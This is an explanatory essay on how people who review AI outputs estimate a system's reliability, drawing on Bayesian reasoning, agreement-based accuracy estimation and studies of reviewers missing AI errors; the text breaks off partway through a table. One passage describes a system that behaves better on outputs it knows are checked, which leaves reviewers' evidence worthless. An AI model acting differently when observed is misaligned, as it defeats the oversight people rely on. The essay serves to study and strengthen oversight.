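# How well people who review AI outputs learn how reliable the system is

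## What does a reviewer of AI outputs see, and what could they learn from it?

Organisations that use an AI system often have a person check its outputs. This reviewer can accept, correct or reject each one. Radiologists review the findings of software that reads scans, and programmers review code that an AI agent has written. Researchers in psychology, law and computer science call this human oversight, and much of their work is about whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes. A reviewer who works with one system for months could also use that experience to judge how far the system deserves trust, though even people who are good at catching mistakes can misjudge this.

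A hypothetical clerk works for a firm that sells data on companies. An AI system extracts revenue, operating profit, debt and number of employees from annual reports. Each figure appears on the clerk's screen beside the page it came from, with a confidence score, and she accepts it or types in another. She receives about a thousand figures a week. Tracing one through the report, with its units and footnotes, takes two minutes, so tracing them all would take more than 33 hours. She has other work to do, so she traces some figures and glances at the rest.

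The clerk judges whether each output, such as a revenue figure, is right. She also judges how often the system gets revenue figures right and in which reports it gets them wrong. This second judgment is an estimate of the system's reliability, the share of its outputs that are correct on a stated kind of task. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines reliability more loosely, as a system's ability to consistently perform its intended function, which may be enough for policy. A reviewer needs the kind of task in the definition, because a system can get revenue right in 99 reports out of 100 and lease obligations right in only 80, and a single average would mislead her about both.

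A reviewer's view of the system's reliability determines how she spends her time. Glancing at most of a thousand figures is defensible if the system is 99.5% reliable, since they contain about five errors, but not if it is 95% reliable and they contain about fifty. Her view also affects which tasks the firm should give the system and when somebody should raise an alarm, since fifteen errors in a week are alarming only to someone who knows that five is normal. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with twelve regular users of generative AI, one of whom openly described how belief affects checking: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Whether that is sensible delegation or negligence depends on whether the user really did know the system was doing a good job.

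Being good at catching errors doesn't guarantee knowing how often the system makes them, or vice versa. A clerk who traces every figure to its source will correct nearly every error, but after a year she may still have no idea whether the system fails in one report out of ten or one out of a hundred. Her manager may know the error rate to a decimal place from a good audit and still be unable to spot the wrong figure in the report on the screen.

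### The roles reviewers hold

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that divides oversight in high-risk settings into layers. In real-time oversight, somebody halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, somebody watches how the system behaves in aggregate over days or weeks, and retrains or redesigns it. In compliance oversight, somebody enforces regulations and contracts. In the paper's radiology example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, a system designer watches for a gradual decline in performance across many patients, and a compliance officer can demand retraining.

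One person can hold roles in more than one layer of oversight. The radiologist who overrides a finding may also report the pattern of false findings to the people who maintain the software. The clerk performs real-time oversight when she corrects a figure, and contributes to systemic oversight when she writes to the data team that figures for small companies have been bad since Tuesday's update. The data team works mostly from her corrections, so it counts an error she misses as a success.

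*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can influence the initial decision, from second-degree overseers, who audit or correct it afterwards. The clerk is a first-degree overseer, and a colleague who samples the finished database every quarter is a second-degree one.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat monitoring a system's performance as an extra duty that an overseer may have, rather than as part of oversight itself. But they also require overseers to have "epistemic access", meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. This narrows the disagreement, because a reviewer who cannot examine everything will not have that knowledge without some idea of where the system fails. Similarly,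 Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as Langer, Lazar and Baum summarise it, requires that overseers be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations as well as override its outputs.

### What reaches the reviewer and what stays hidden

The clerk mostly sees the output itself, a number in the right format and of a believable size. She learns very little from it about the system's reliability, because a good system and a mediocre one both produce numbers that look right. The diagnostic value of an observation depends on how much more probable it is with a reliable system than with an unreliable one, or the reverse.

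Her own answer is better evidence. If she works out a figure herself and the system's figure matches, that counts in the system's favour, but less than it seems to, because both may have missed the same footnote. The confidence score is the system's own estimate, and until somebody compares past scores with past errors, she can't know how often outputs scored 92 are correct. Contradictions between outputs are rarer but stronger evidence. Suppose the system puts a company's total revenue at 410 million, but its figures for the three divisions add up to 460 million, and the divisions sell nothing to each other. At least one of the four figures must be wrong, though she can't tell which without opening the report. Sometimes evidence arrives later, when a customer complains or when next year's report prints this year's revenue for comparison and it doesn't match the database.

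The clerk mostly lacks ground truth, the correct answer from a source independent of both her and the system. She can get it more easily than many reviewers can, because finding the figure in the report takes her two minutes. Someone who reviews an AI's forecasts has to wait for the outcome, and someone who reviews its rejections of job applicants may never learn how those applicants would have done.

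She also sees only the outputs that the firm sends her. Suppose it sends her the figures with a confidence score below 95 and passes the rest straight into the database. If the scores track accuracy at all, the thousand figures she reviews will have a higher error rate than the system's output as a whole, and she will underestimate the system's reliability if she takes that rate for the overall one. She will also learn nothing about errors in the figures that scored 95 or above.

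In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economics experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) observes that users rarely see a system's data, objectives or error structure directly and must rely on signals such as explanations, performance feedback and interface features. Sometimes reviewers also cannot see the effect of their own work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, participants who gave feedback to an AI system complained that the impact of their feedback was unclear; one said they "don't know whether it helps".

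### Belief, trust and reliance

The word "trust" covers several things in this literature. The clerk's belief about the system is an estimate, for example that 97 of every 100 revenue figures are right. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from organisational psychology, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. Reliance is behaviour. The clerk relies on a figure when she lets it through, whatever she believes about the system.

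Schlicker and colleagues expect belief, trust and behaviour to generally go together, but they also describe exceptions. High stakes can stop people from acting on their trust. The clerk may trust the system and still trace a figure by hand because a bank will use it in a loan decision. Time pressure can make people rely on a system more than they trust it. At five o'clock on the last day of the quarter, she accepts sixty figures unread, and anyone reading the log would mistake her hurry for confidence in the system.

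So it matters what an experimenter measured. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people come to trust a helpful assistant more than an unhelpful one only if they get feedback on its accuracy. They mainly measured reliance, by recording whether participants ended up with the assistant's answer and how far their confidence shifted towards it. Irlenbusch uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty and limited control, and warns that use or delegation alone cannot establish whether the reliance was warranted.

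Calibration has the same ambiguity. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) uses it to mean a match between a person's level of trust and the system's trustworthiness, while Irlenbusch uses it to mean relying on AI where it improves decisions. For what reviewers learn, the relevant match is between a reviewer's estimate of the system's reliability and its actual reliability. A clerk who is well calibrated in this sense will still rely on the system too much if her quota is impossible to meet.

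### From seeing an error to acting on it

It takes five steps for an error in the system's output to lead to a sensible change in how the clerk works. She has to see the output, notice the error, infer something about the system, apply that to the next case, and act. The early steps are based on psychological models of how people judge one another. Schlicker and colleagues hold that to assess a system accurately, a person must have relevant cues available, detect them and use them. *Trust in AI* (2024) explains that "using" cues here means interpreting them correctly. Gaube and colleagues likewise name availability, detection and interpretation as preconditions for monitoring. The clerk must also apply what she infers and act on it, because an accurate view of the system protects people only if it affects her next decision.

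Suppose the clerk's system takes last year's figure whenever a company prints the current year in the right-hand column of its accounts. Most of the companies in her queue print it on the left. The error is easy to miss because the wrong figure is plausible and appears on the page the system cites.

Perhaps the system is highly confident about these figures, so they skip the clerk's queue and go straight into the database. She then never sees the error, and neither skill nor training would help her catch it.

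Even if the figure does reach the reviewer, she can check it conscientiously and still miss an error. She may look for 4,210 on the page, find it, and accept the output. Dissanayake and colleagues saw something similar in a controlled study of 36 participants, who completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect without any outward sign. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks, did not produce evidence that could have exposed the defect, or had such evidence and misread it.

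Suppose instead that she notices four of these errors in a week and corrects them all. Her database is clean, but because she treats the errors as separate slips, she knows no more about the system than she did at the start of the week.

A more reflective clerk sees the pattern and concludes that the system has trouble with right-hand columns. Then a small chain of bakeries submits a two-page filing in large print, with three lines of figures and the newest year on the right. It looks so easy that she approves it without checking and saves her attention for a 300-page bank report, which the system handles perfectly. Her conclusion was correct, but she didn't apply it to the bakery filing because she judged that filing by how hard it would have been for a person. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) calls this habit human projection. In its laboratory experiments, ChatGPT's performance on maths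 tasks was uncorrelated with how difficult people find them, but participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict it.

Finally, the clerk may know all this, recognise the bakery filing for what it is, and still let it through. She may have a quota of two hundred figures a day, or no way to flag a batch on her screen, or she may have seen the last person who flagged one criticised for slowing the work down. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight, and only one of them, epistemic access, concerns knowledge. The others are the power to change something, control over one's own actions, and intentions that fit the role. People may also fail to act on a good opinion of a system. Irlenbusch cites experiments by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf in which feedback on performance increased people's reliance on AI but rarely removed their wish to keep control. He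 adds that people who remain answerable for the outcome may reasonably hesitate.

The system makes the same mistake in each of these versions, so an auditor who only counted mistakes could not tell which version had occurred. The versions need different remedies. Sending the clerk more of the confident outputs won't help if the clerk checks only that the number is on the page, and a lesson on column order won't help a clerk who already knows about it but has no time.

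### Inference neglect

The clerk who corrected four errors and concluded nothing shows what we may call inference neglect, which is failing to draw a conclusion about the system even though one's own observations support it. This is a working label, not an established term in the literature. It applies only if the relevant observations reached her, she took them in, and they were strong enough to support the conclusion.

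That last condition is easy to overlook. If half of all reports had the current year on the right, and column order made no difference to the system, all four errors would still fall in such reports one time in sixteen, and a cautious person might dismiss the pattern as chance. If only one report in ten had this layout, the chance would be one in ten thousand, and the clerk would have strong evidence that column order matters, even if she didn't realize it.

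Showing a reviewer the log of her own corrections could distinguish inference neglect from similar problems. If the log contains no pattern, she lacked information, which isn't neglect. If there is a pattern and she sees it only when shown the log, that is inference neglect. If she says she has known about the pattern for weeks, she has the right belief but either isn't acting on it or isn't allowed to.

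Economists use a confusingly similar term, "AI neglect", for responding too little to an AI tool's signal. In a study of more than 225 radiologists, described in an MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy interview, the radiologists gave too little weight to the predictions of an AI tool that on its own outperformed about three-quarters of them. The researchers attributed this almost entirely to AI neglect. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people checking facts online responded too weakly to AI, but more because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Both findings concern how much weight people give an AI's answer when deciding a single case. A radiologist could know precisely how good the tool is and still give it too little weight, or could overrate it after years of using it without examining how well it performed.

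Inference neglect itself is hard to measure, as the closest evidence shows. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 participants completed 7,200 trials on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each trial, they saw an AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of trials.

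Biswas and colleagues note that a flat report may hide a small change that the participant rounded away or did not bother to enter, so they do not conclude that two-thirds of the evidence was wasted. On the Bayesian benchmark they use, a participant who starts at 80%, and holds that estimate as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier observations, should rise to about 82% after one more success and fall to about 73% after a failure. Hardly anyone would bother to move a slider by two points, but a seven-point change is more likely to be entered, and reports did move more often when the outcome was further from what the participant had expected. A flat report is evidence that the participant neglected the observations only if they called for a visible change, so one first has to work out how large the change should have been.

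## How much can routine outputs reveal about a system's reliability?

Bayes' rule gives the size of that change for an ideal reasoner who sees only what the reviewer sees, so it is a fair standard for real reviewers. When a reviewer is wrong about the system, comparing their belief with this standard shows whether the evidence was poor or the reviewer failed to use good evidence.

### What fifty clean outputs are worth

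Suppose the clerk's firm has installed one of two extraction systems and nobody has told her which. System A errs on 2% of its outputs and system B on 10%. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the system is A, divided by its probability if the system is B. When the clerk traces a figure and finds it correct, the ratio is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. When she finds an error, it is 0.02/0.10, or five to one in favour of B. If she starts out 50% confident that the system is A, one correct figure raises her confidence to 52%, and one error cuts it to 17%.

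If she traces fifty figures and all are correct, the small ratios from the individual figures multiply to (0.98/0.90)^50, or about 71 to 1 in favour of A.

But that assumes she catches every error. Suppose she notices only 30% of them and never mistakes a correct figure for a wrong one. She will notice an error in 0.3 × 2% = 0.6% of A's outputs and in 0.3 × 10% = 3% of B's, so a run of B's outputs in which she notices no errors is much less surprising than it would be if she caught them all.

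| | She catches every error | She catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of noticing no error in fifty outputs from A | 0.98^50 = 36.4% | 0.994^50 = 74.0% |
| Chance of noticing no error in fifty outputs from B | 0.90^50 = 0.515% | 0.97^50 = 21.8% |
| Likelihood ratio in favour of A | about 71 | about 3.4 |

If the reviewer starts at even odds that she has the good system and wrongly believes that she catches every error, she will end up 98.6% sure that she has it, when she should be 77% sure. At her real catch rate, she would need to see about 174 clean outputs, meaning outputs in which she finds no errors, to justify being 98.6% sure. She can't work out her catch rate from a run of clean outputs, but someone could estimate it by planting known errors in her queue.

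The catch rate affects how much evidence the clean outputs provide, which can reverse the conclusion. It does not change the weight of a noticed error, since 3% divided by 0.6% is still five. Suppose she notices exactly one error among the fifty outputs. If she catches every error, the other 49 outputs outweigh it and the evidence favours A by about 13 to 1. If she catches 30% of errors, the same record favours B by about 1.5 to 1.

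The two systems may also differ in how visible their errors are. If A's few errors are glaring, such as a revenue figure with three zeros missing, and B's are plausible numbers from the wrong column, the clerk might catch all of A's but only one in ten of B's. She would then notice errors in 2% of A's outputs and only 1% of B's. Fifty outputs without a noticed error would now favour B, the worse system, by about 1.7 to 1.

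### When nothing has gone wrong yet

If a reviewer has fully checked n outputs and found no errors, the 95% upper limit on the system's error rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If errors are independent, a system with error rate e produces n correct outputs in a row with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for e gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications.

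Clean runs are common even when the system makes errors. If the error rate is 1%, about 37% of clerks who each trace a hundred figures will find nothing wrong (0.99^100). By the rule of three, those clerks can claim only that the error rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 1%, a clerk must trace 300 figures without finding an error, which takes ten hours at two minutes each. To show that it is below 0.1%, she needs 3,000 figures and a hundred hours. If she catches only 30% of errors, the upper limit after n figures with no errors found rises from 3/n to 3/(0.3n), which is 10% for a hundred figures.

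The limit is the error rate above which a run this long with no errors would occur less than one time in twenty. It is not an estimate of the actual rate. The best estimate depends on what the reviewer knew beforehand, especially when she has seen no errors. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give a medical example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A contrast agent used in radiology causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and 167 patients have received a new agent without a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old agent. But someone who expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and was 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, should now be 95% sure that it is below 0.11%.

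A reviewer's prior knowledge of a system can be represented as imaginary earlier cases. If that knowledge is equivalent to having seen *a* errors in *m* outputs, and the reviewer then sees *r* errors in *n* more, they should expect an error in the next output with probability (a + r)/(m + n). Biswas and colleagues used a Bayesian benchmark of this kind, with ten imaginary cases. Two reviewers who have seen identical records can therefore hold different views of a system without either having made a mistake, and an experimenter has to know what each believed at the start to judge whether one of them is wrong.

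Acting on the upper limit for a test's false-positive rate can be the less cautious choice, because it makes a positive result look less likely to be correct. Winkler and colleagues give the example of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected one baby in 250,000. The chance that she had it was 1.8% with the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate, and 5.3% with their best estimate of that rate.

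Something similar can happen to the clerk. Suppose a colleague audits fifty figures and finds no errors, which puts the upper limit on the system's error rate at 6%. The clerk's best estimate, from the system's longer record, is 1%, and she herself misreads 2% of figures. When she and the system disagree and one of them is right, the odds are about three to one that the system is wrong if its error rate is 6%, but two to one that she is wrong if its rate is 1%. If she uses the upper limit as her estimate, she will overrule the system when she should recheck the figure.

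### What agreement reveals without ground truth

A clerk who traces a figure to its source can see whether the system was right. Many reviewers have nothing to trace, so they can only form their own answer and compare it with the system's. For example, a reviewer might have to judge whether a company is facing a lawsuit that could ruin it, a question with two possible answers. She writes down her answer before looking at the system's.

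Let p be her accuracy, q the system's, and a the share of cases in which they agree. With two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and rearranging this gives

q = (a − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If a reviewer is right 80% of the time and agrees with the system in 74% of cases, then the system's accuracy is q = (0.74 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.9, which is higher than hers. If she took the agreement rate as the system's reliability, she would put it at 74%, but even a perfect system would agree with her only 80% of the time.

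At p = 0.5 the method fails. A reviewer who tosses a coin agrees with the system half the time, however good the system is, and the formula divides by zero. Just above 0.5 the method is nearly as bad, because the formula divides any sampling error in a by 2p − 1, which is close to zero. With a hundred cases and p = 0.8, the estimate of q has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points, and narrowing that to 5 points takes about 820 cases. With p = 0.55, the reviewer learns almost nothing about q from a hundred cases.

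She also has to know p. If she is right 80% of the time but believes it is 90%, the same agreement rate gives her q = (0.74 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.8, which is ten points too low. If she believes that she is never wrong, she blames the system for every disagreement and estimates its reliability at 74%. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, warn against this in medicine, where it is tempting to treat a senior clinician's diagnoses as error-free when assessing somebody else's. If she instead underrates her accuracy at 75%, she overrates the system and concludes that it is 98% reliable.

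Independence is a more serious problem, because she can't check it by comparing answers. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give a version of the agreement equation that does without it:

agreement rate = 1 − (first error rate) − (second error rate) + 2 × (rate at which both err)

If the reviewer errs on 20% of cases and agrees with the system on 74%, the system's error rate must equal 6% plus twice the rate at which both err. If their errors are independent, both err on 2% of cases and the system's error rate is 10%. If both err on 7% of cases because the same misleading paragraph fools them both, the system's error rate is 20%, but the reviewer still sees 74% agreement. Without any assumption about shared errors, the system's reliability could be anywhere from 54% to 94%.

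The reviewer can come to share the system's errors if she sees its answer first and it influences hers. She will then agree with the system more often, and the extra agreement will inflate the formula's estimate of the system's reliability.

A reviewer learns more from questions with many possible answers. Two people who independently misread a revenue figure will rarely arrive at the same wrong number, so agreement usually means that both are right, and the agreement rate a is close to pq. Even a reviewer who is right only half the time therefore learns something about the system's reliability. But agreement can mislead her if she and the system are prone to the same mistake. If both copy last year's figure from the right-hand column, they will agree on the wrong number.

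### Adding more judges

With a third judge, nobody's accuracy has to be known in advance. Walter and Irwig explain this by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent counts the judges' answers provide. For a yes-or-no question, each judge has two unknown error rates, one for false alarms and one for misses, and the true share of "yes" cases is also unknown. Two judges therefore leave five unknowns but provide only three independent counts, while with three judges there are seven of each. The reviewer's formula works with two judges only because it treats her accuracy as known and assumes that each judge errs equally often on "yes" and "no" cases.

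Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave the best-known method for estimating both the correct answers and how often each judge errs when neither is known. It starts with a guess at the correct answer in each case, such as the majority view. It uses these guesses to estimate each judge's error rate, then revises them by giving more weight to the judges who seem more accurate. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Dawid and Skene applied the method to five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

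Walter and Irwig fitted the same kind of model to the judgements of three radiologists, who had each checked chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining of the lungs. Without any record of who had the condition, the model estimated that the radiologists missed 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of cases. Treating the majority view as the truth gives lower rates of 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%, because a case that two radiologists miss then counts as healthy. The model's estimates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. The second radiologist looks the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that this may be because the other two made the same errors.

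Platanios and colleagues tested how much the independence assumption matters by estimating error rates from agreement alone and checking the estimates against the correct answers. The judges were three programs that sorted noun phrases into categories such as "river" or "fruit". Estimates that assumed independence were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were impossible values. The developers had tried hard to make the programs err independently, but pairs still erred together roughly nine times as often as independence predicts. A method that finds the least dependent errors consistent with the agreement rates, and that used a fourth program, was off by 0.5 points. On a harder task with brain scans, the same method was off by 4.4 points with eight judges and 11 points with four.

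Even if judges' errors are perfectly independent, three judges who are each right 90% of the time agree exactly as often as three who are each wrong 90% of the time, because replacing every error rate e with 1 − e leaves the agreement rates unchanged. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to assume that the judges do better than chance, which is usually reasonable but may not be for a trick question.

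Statisticians have since found other ways to get the same estimates. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the covariances between the judges' answers. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) adapts a method from medical testing that needs only two judges if both assess two sets of cases. This yields six counts for six unknowns, provided that each judge's error rates are the same in both sets. A clerk who compared her answers with the system's on small firms and on banks would have to assume that her error rates, and the system's, were the same for both groups, which she has good reason to doubt.

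Contradictions between a system's own outputs, such as division revenues that don't add up to the total, are evidence of error that doesn't require a second judge. In a later paper with the same main title, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) combine such logical constraints with agreement, and their estimates again come within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. The constraints also give a minimum error rate with very few assumptions. If 3% of reports contain figures that cannot all be true, at least 3% contain an error.

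Researchers now apply these methods to the outputs of language models. *ExeCRE* (2026) uses Dawid and Skene's model to estimate the reliability of AI-written programs from whether they behave alike on the same inputs. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the same model to two AI classifiers, starting the procedure from 400 cases that people labelled. Two classifiers alone are too few to determine the error rates. Both papers assume that, for any given correct answer, the judges make errors independently of one another.

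Language models do not seem to make their errors independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on 1,000 items with known answers and found that their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, though fewer than one item of the second kind would be expected if their errors were independent. So of the 341 items on which the judges were all right or all wrong, they were all wrong on 15%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth 3.5 independent ones, and found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

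Running one model several times doesn't reliably expose its errors either. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight configurations of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. All eight agreed on 908 of 1,199 questions, but on 191 of those their label differed from the human coders' label. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, since a question about funding for a women's refuge could reasonably count as crime or as social welfare. A reviewer who trusted every unanimous label would not have checked any of the 191.

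### When the record is a poor guide

Reviewers often see a non-random sample of a system's outputs, although the calculations so far assume a random one. Yorke also tested a hypothetical rule that sends an output to a human whenever a score extracted from the model falls below 0.99. Under the default configuration, the rule flagged 36% of outputs. The system matched the human coders on 69.6% of all questions and 83.6% of the unflagged ones, which implies that it matched them on only about 45% of the flagged ones. A reviewer who saw only the flagged outputs and counted the errors perfectly would think the system was wrong more often than right.

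She also couldn't apply a standard correction, because the selection depends on the set-up. With the same threshold, the share of outputs flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the eight configurations. Yorke acknowledges that part of this variation may be an artefact, because in configurations where the model wrote out its reasoning first, the score may have come from a point before the final answer.

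Outputs can also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If the clerk's fifty figures come from five reports, and the system's typical error is to misread the units of a whole report, she has closer to five observations than fifty. By the exact calculation behind the rule of three, five clean reports are compatible with an error in as many as 45% of reports. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows how much this kind of miscounting can mislead. In samples of a hundred comparisons, each with ten judges, a test that treated all thousand votes as separate evidence found a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each comparison once.

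A change in the tasks can alter a system's reliability even if the system stays the same. The system discussed earlier gets revenue right in 99% of reports but lease obligations in only 80%. If nine figures in ten are revenue and the rest are lease obligations, its overall reliability is 97.1%. If the firm wins a client who cares about leases and the mix becomes half and half, this falls to 89.5%. The clerk could not have predicted the drop from her long record with revenue, and a record of fifty figures in the old mix would have contained only about five lease obligations.

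A model update can make the record obsolete, and suppliers can replace a model without changing its name. Yorke reran the default configuration about five months after the original runs, using a model name that did not refer to a fixed version, so the comparison could not separate the effect of the configurations from changes in the model. An ideal reasoner would discount old evidence after an update. If the clerk thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that last night's update turned system A into system B, her odds in favour of A cannot exceed nine to one this morning, however many clean outputs she saw before the update. She can raise those odds only by checking new outputs.

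The hardest case is a system that behaves differently when observed. This could happen without deception if the firm ran a slower, more careful version of the model on the clerk's queue and a cheaper one on everything else. Suppose system B errs on 2% of the outputs she checks and on 10% of the rest. Everything she observes is then as probable with B as with A, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds won't change however many outputs she checks. To learn anything about the rest, she has to check outputs drawn at random after the system has produced them, when it is too late for the firm's software or the model to treat them differently.

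## Do reviewers notice the errors they would have to learn from?

When the clerk accepts a wrong revenue figure, the mistake goes into the database and she counts the figure as one the system got right. If she catches only one error in five, a system that gets 10% of figures wrong seems to her to get only 2% wrong. When a reviewer catches few errors, a run of outputs that look correct is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

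Missed errors make the system look more reliable, which gives the clerk less reason to trace its figures, so she can miss more errors. She can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct figure, but she then has to find a replacement, which gives her a chance to discover that she was wrong. When she accepts a wrong figure, nothing prompts her to check it again.

### Errors that leave no sign

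The programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues shows in detail how people miss silent errors, which leave no visible sign in the output. Each participant completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect and one with a defect that automatic checks caught. The code had to pass these checks before participants could hand it in, so they could hardly overlook a visible failure. They were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

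Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the study has usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were barely more confident when they had fixed the defect (an average of 4.30 in the first round, compared with 4.12 when they had missed it), so their confidence was very little help in deciding which code to recheck.

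In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory checks, but often what they did could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the defect, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero.

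In 23 cases participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants misread that evidence five times, and four times they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. In about half of all cases they never saw evidence of the defect, so better reasoning about what they saw would not have helped.

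Participants had some sense of how hard they had looked. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on average when they caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who caught one defect and missed another rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. They also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 where they did not. These figures may exaggerate the value of effort, since finding a defect creates extra work and probably makes people feel thorough afterwards.

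### Errors in plain view

People can also fail to correct an error when the correct answer is on the page. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and the others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly labelled the proposed mark as coming from a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

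The proposed mark was three points away from the fair mark, and the teachers' own marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points away on average, depending on the version. When the proposed mark was too low, teachers were further from the fair mark if they thought the proposed mark came from an AI (1.58 points) than if they thought it came from a colleague (1.38 points). These raw averages differ by about 14%. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between teachers. When the proposed mark was too high, its supposed source made no significant difference.

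Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect largely to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and on average teachers rated the human marker as more able whether the mark was harsh or lenient. The experiment also measured correction rather than noticing, so some teachers may have noticed the error and settled on a compromise. But if teachers overlook more of an AI's harsh marks than a colleague's, they will come to think the AI is the better marker even when both make the same mistakes.

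More time does not necessarily help reviewers notice errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, paid 106 freelancers to assess answers by GPT-4, a model from 2023, to 48 questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and the translation of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and GPT-4 chose the wrong one on twelve questions. Participants knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They rated how likely each answer was to be correct before they saw GPT-4's choice, after they saw it, and again after about twenty minutes of online research.

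On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence rose more for the right ones. They ended up choosing the right answer on 73% to 74% of questions. They would have scored 75% if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers unread.

A participant can reasonably become somewhat more confident in an answer after looking for evidence against it and finding none. Suppose she is 75% confident, and her research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If she finds nothing, her confidence should rise to 81%. But across all the wrong answers, including those she exposes, her average confidence should fall from 75% to 57%. Research that somebody weighs correctly cannot, on average, raise their confidence in wrong answers.

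The freelancers' confidence rose, so they must have given too much weight to finding no contradiction, or to facts that happened to fit the answer. One who became more confident in a wrong answer reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Half the participants received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but the list did not improve their overall results. Experts who reviewed the lists for the twelve wrong answers judged that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

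### What the reviewer sees beside the output

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 crowd workers a task much like the clerk's. They checked fifteen answers, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. The researchers had replaced some answers with plausible wrong ones, so that 70% were correct on average. One group could consult the whole article. Another saw three paragraphs picked out by a search algorithm, and another saw a second AI's explanation of why the answer was or wasn't correct.

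| | Whole article | Retrieved paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Correct answers accepted (calculated) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
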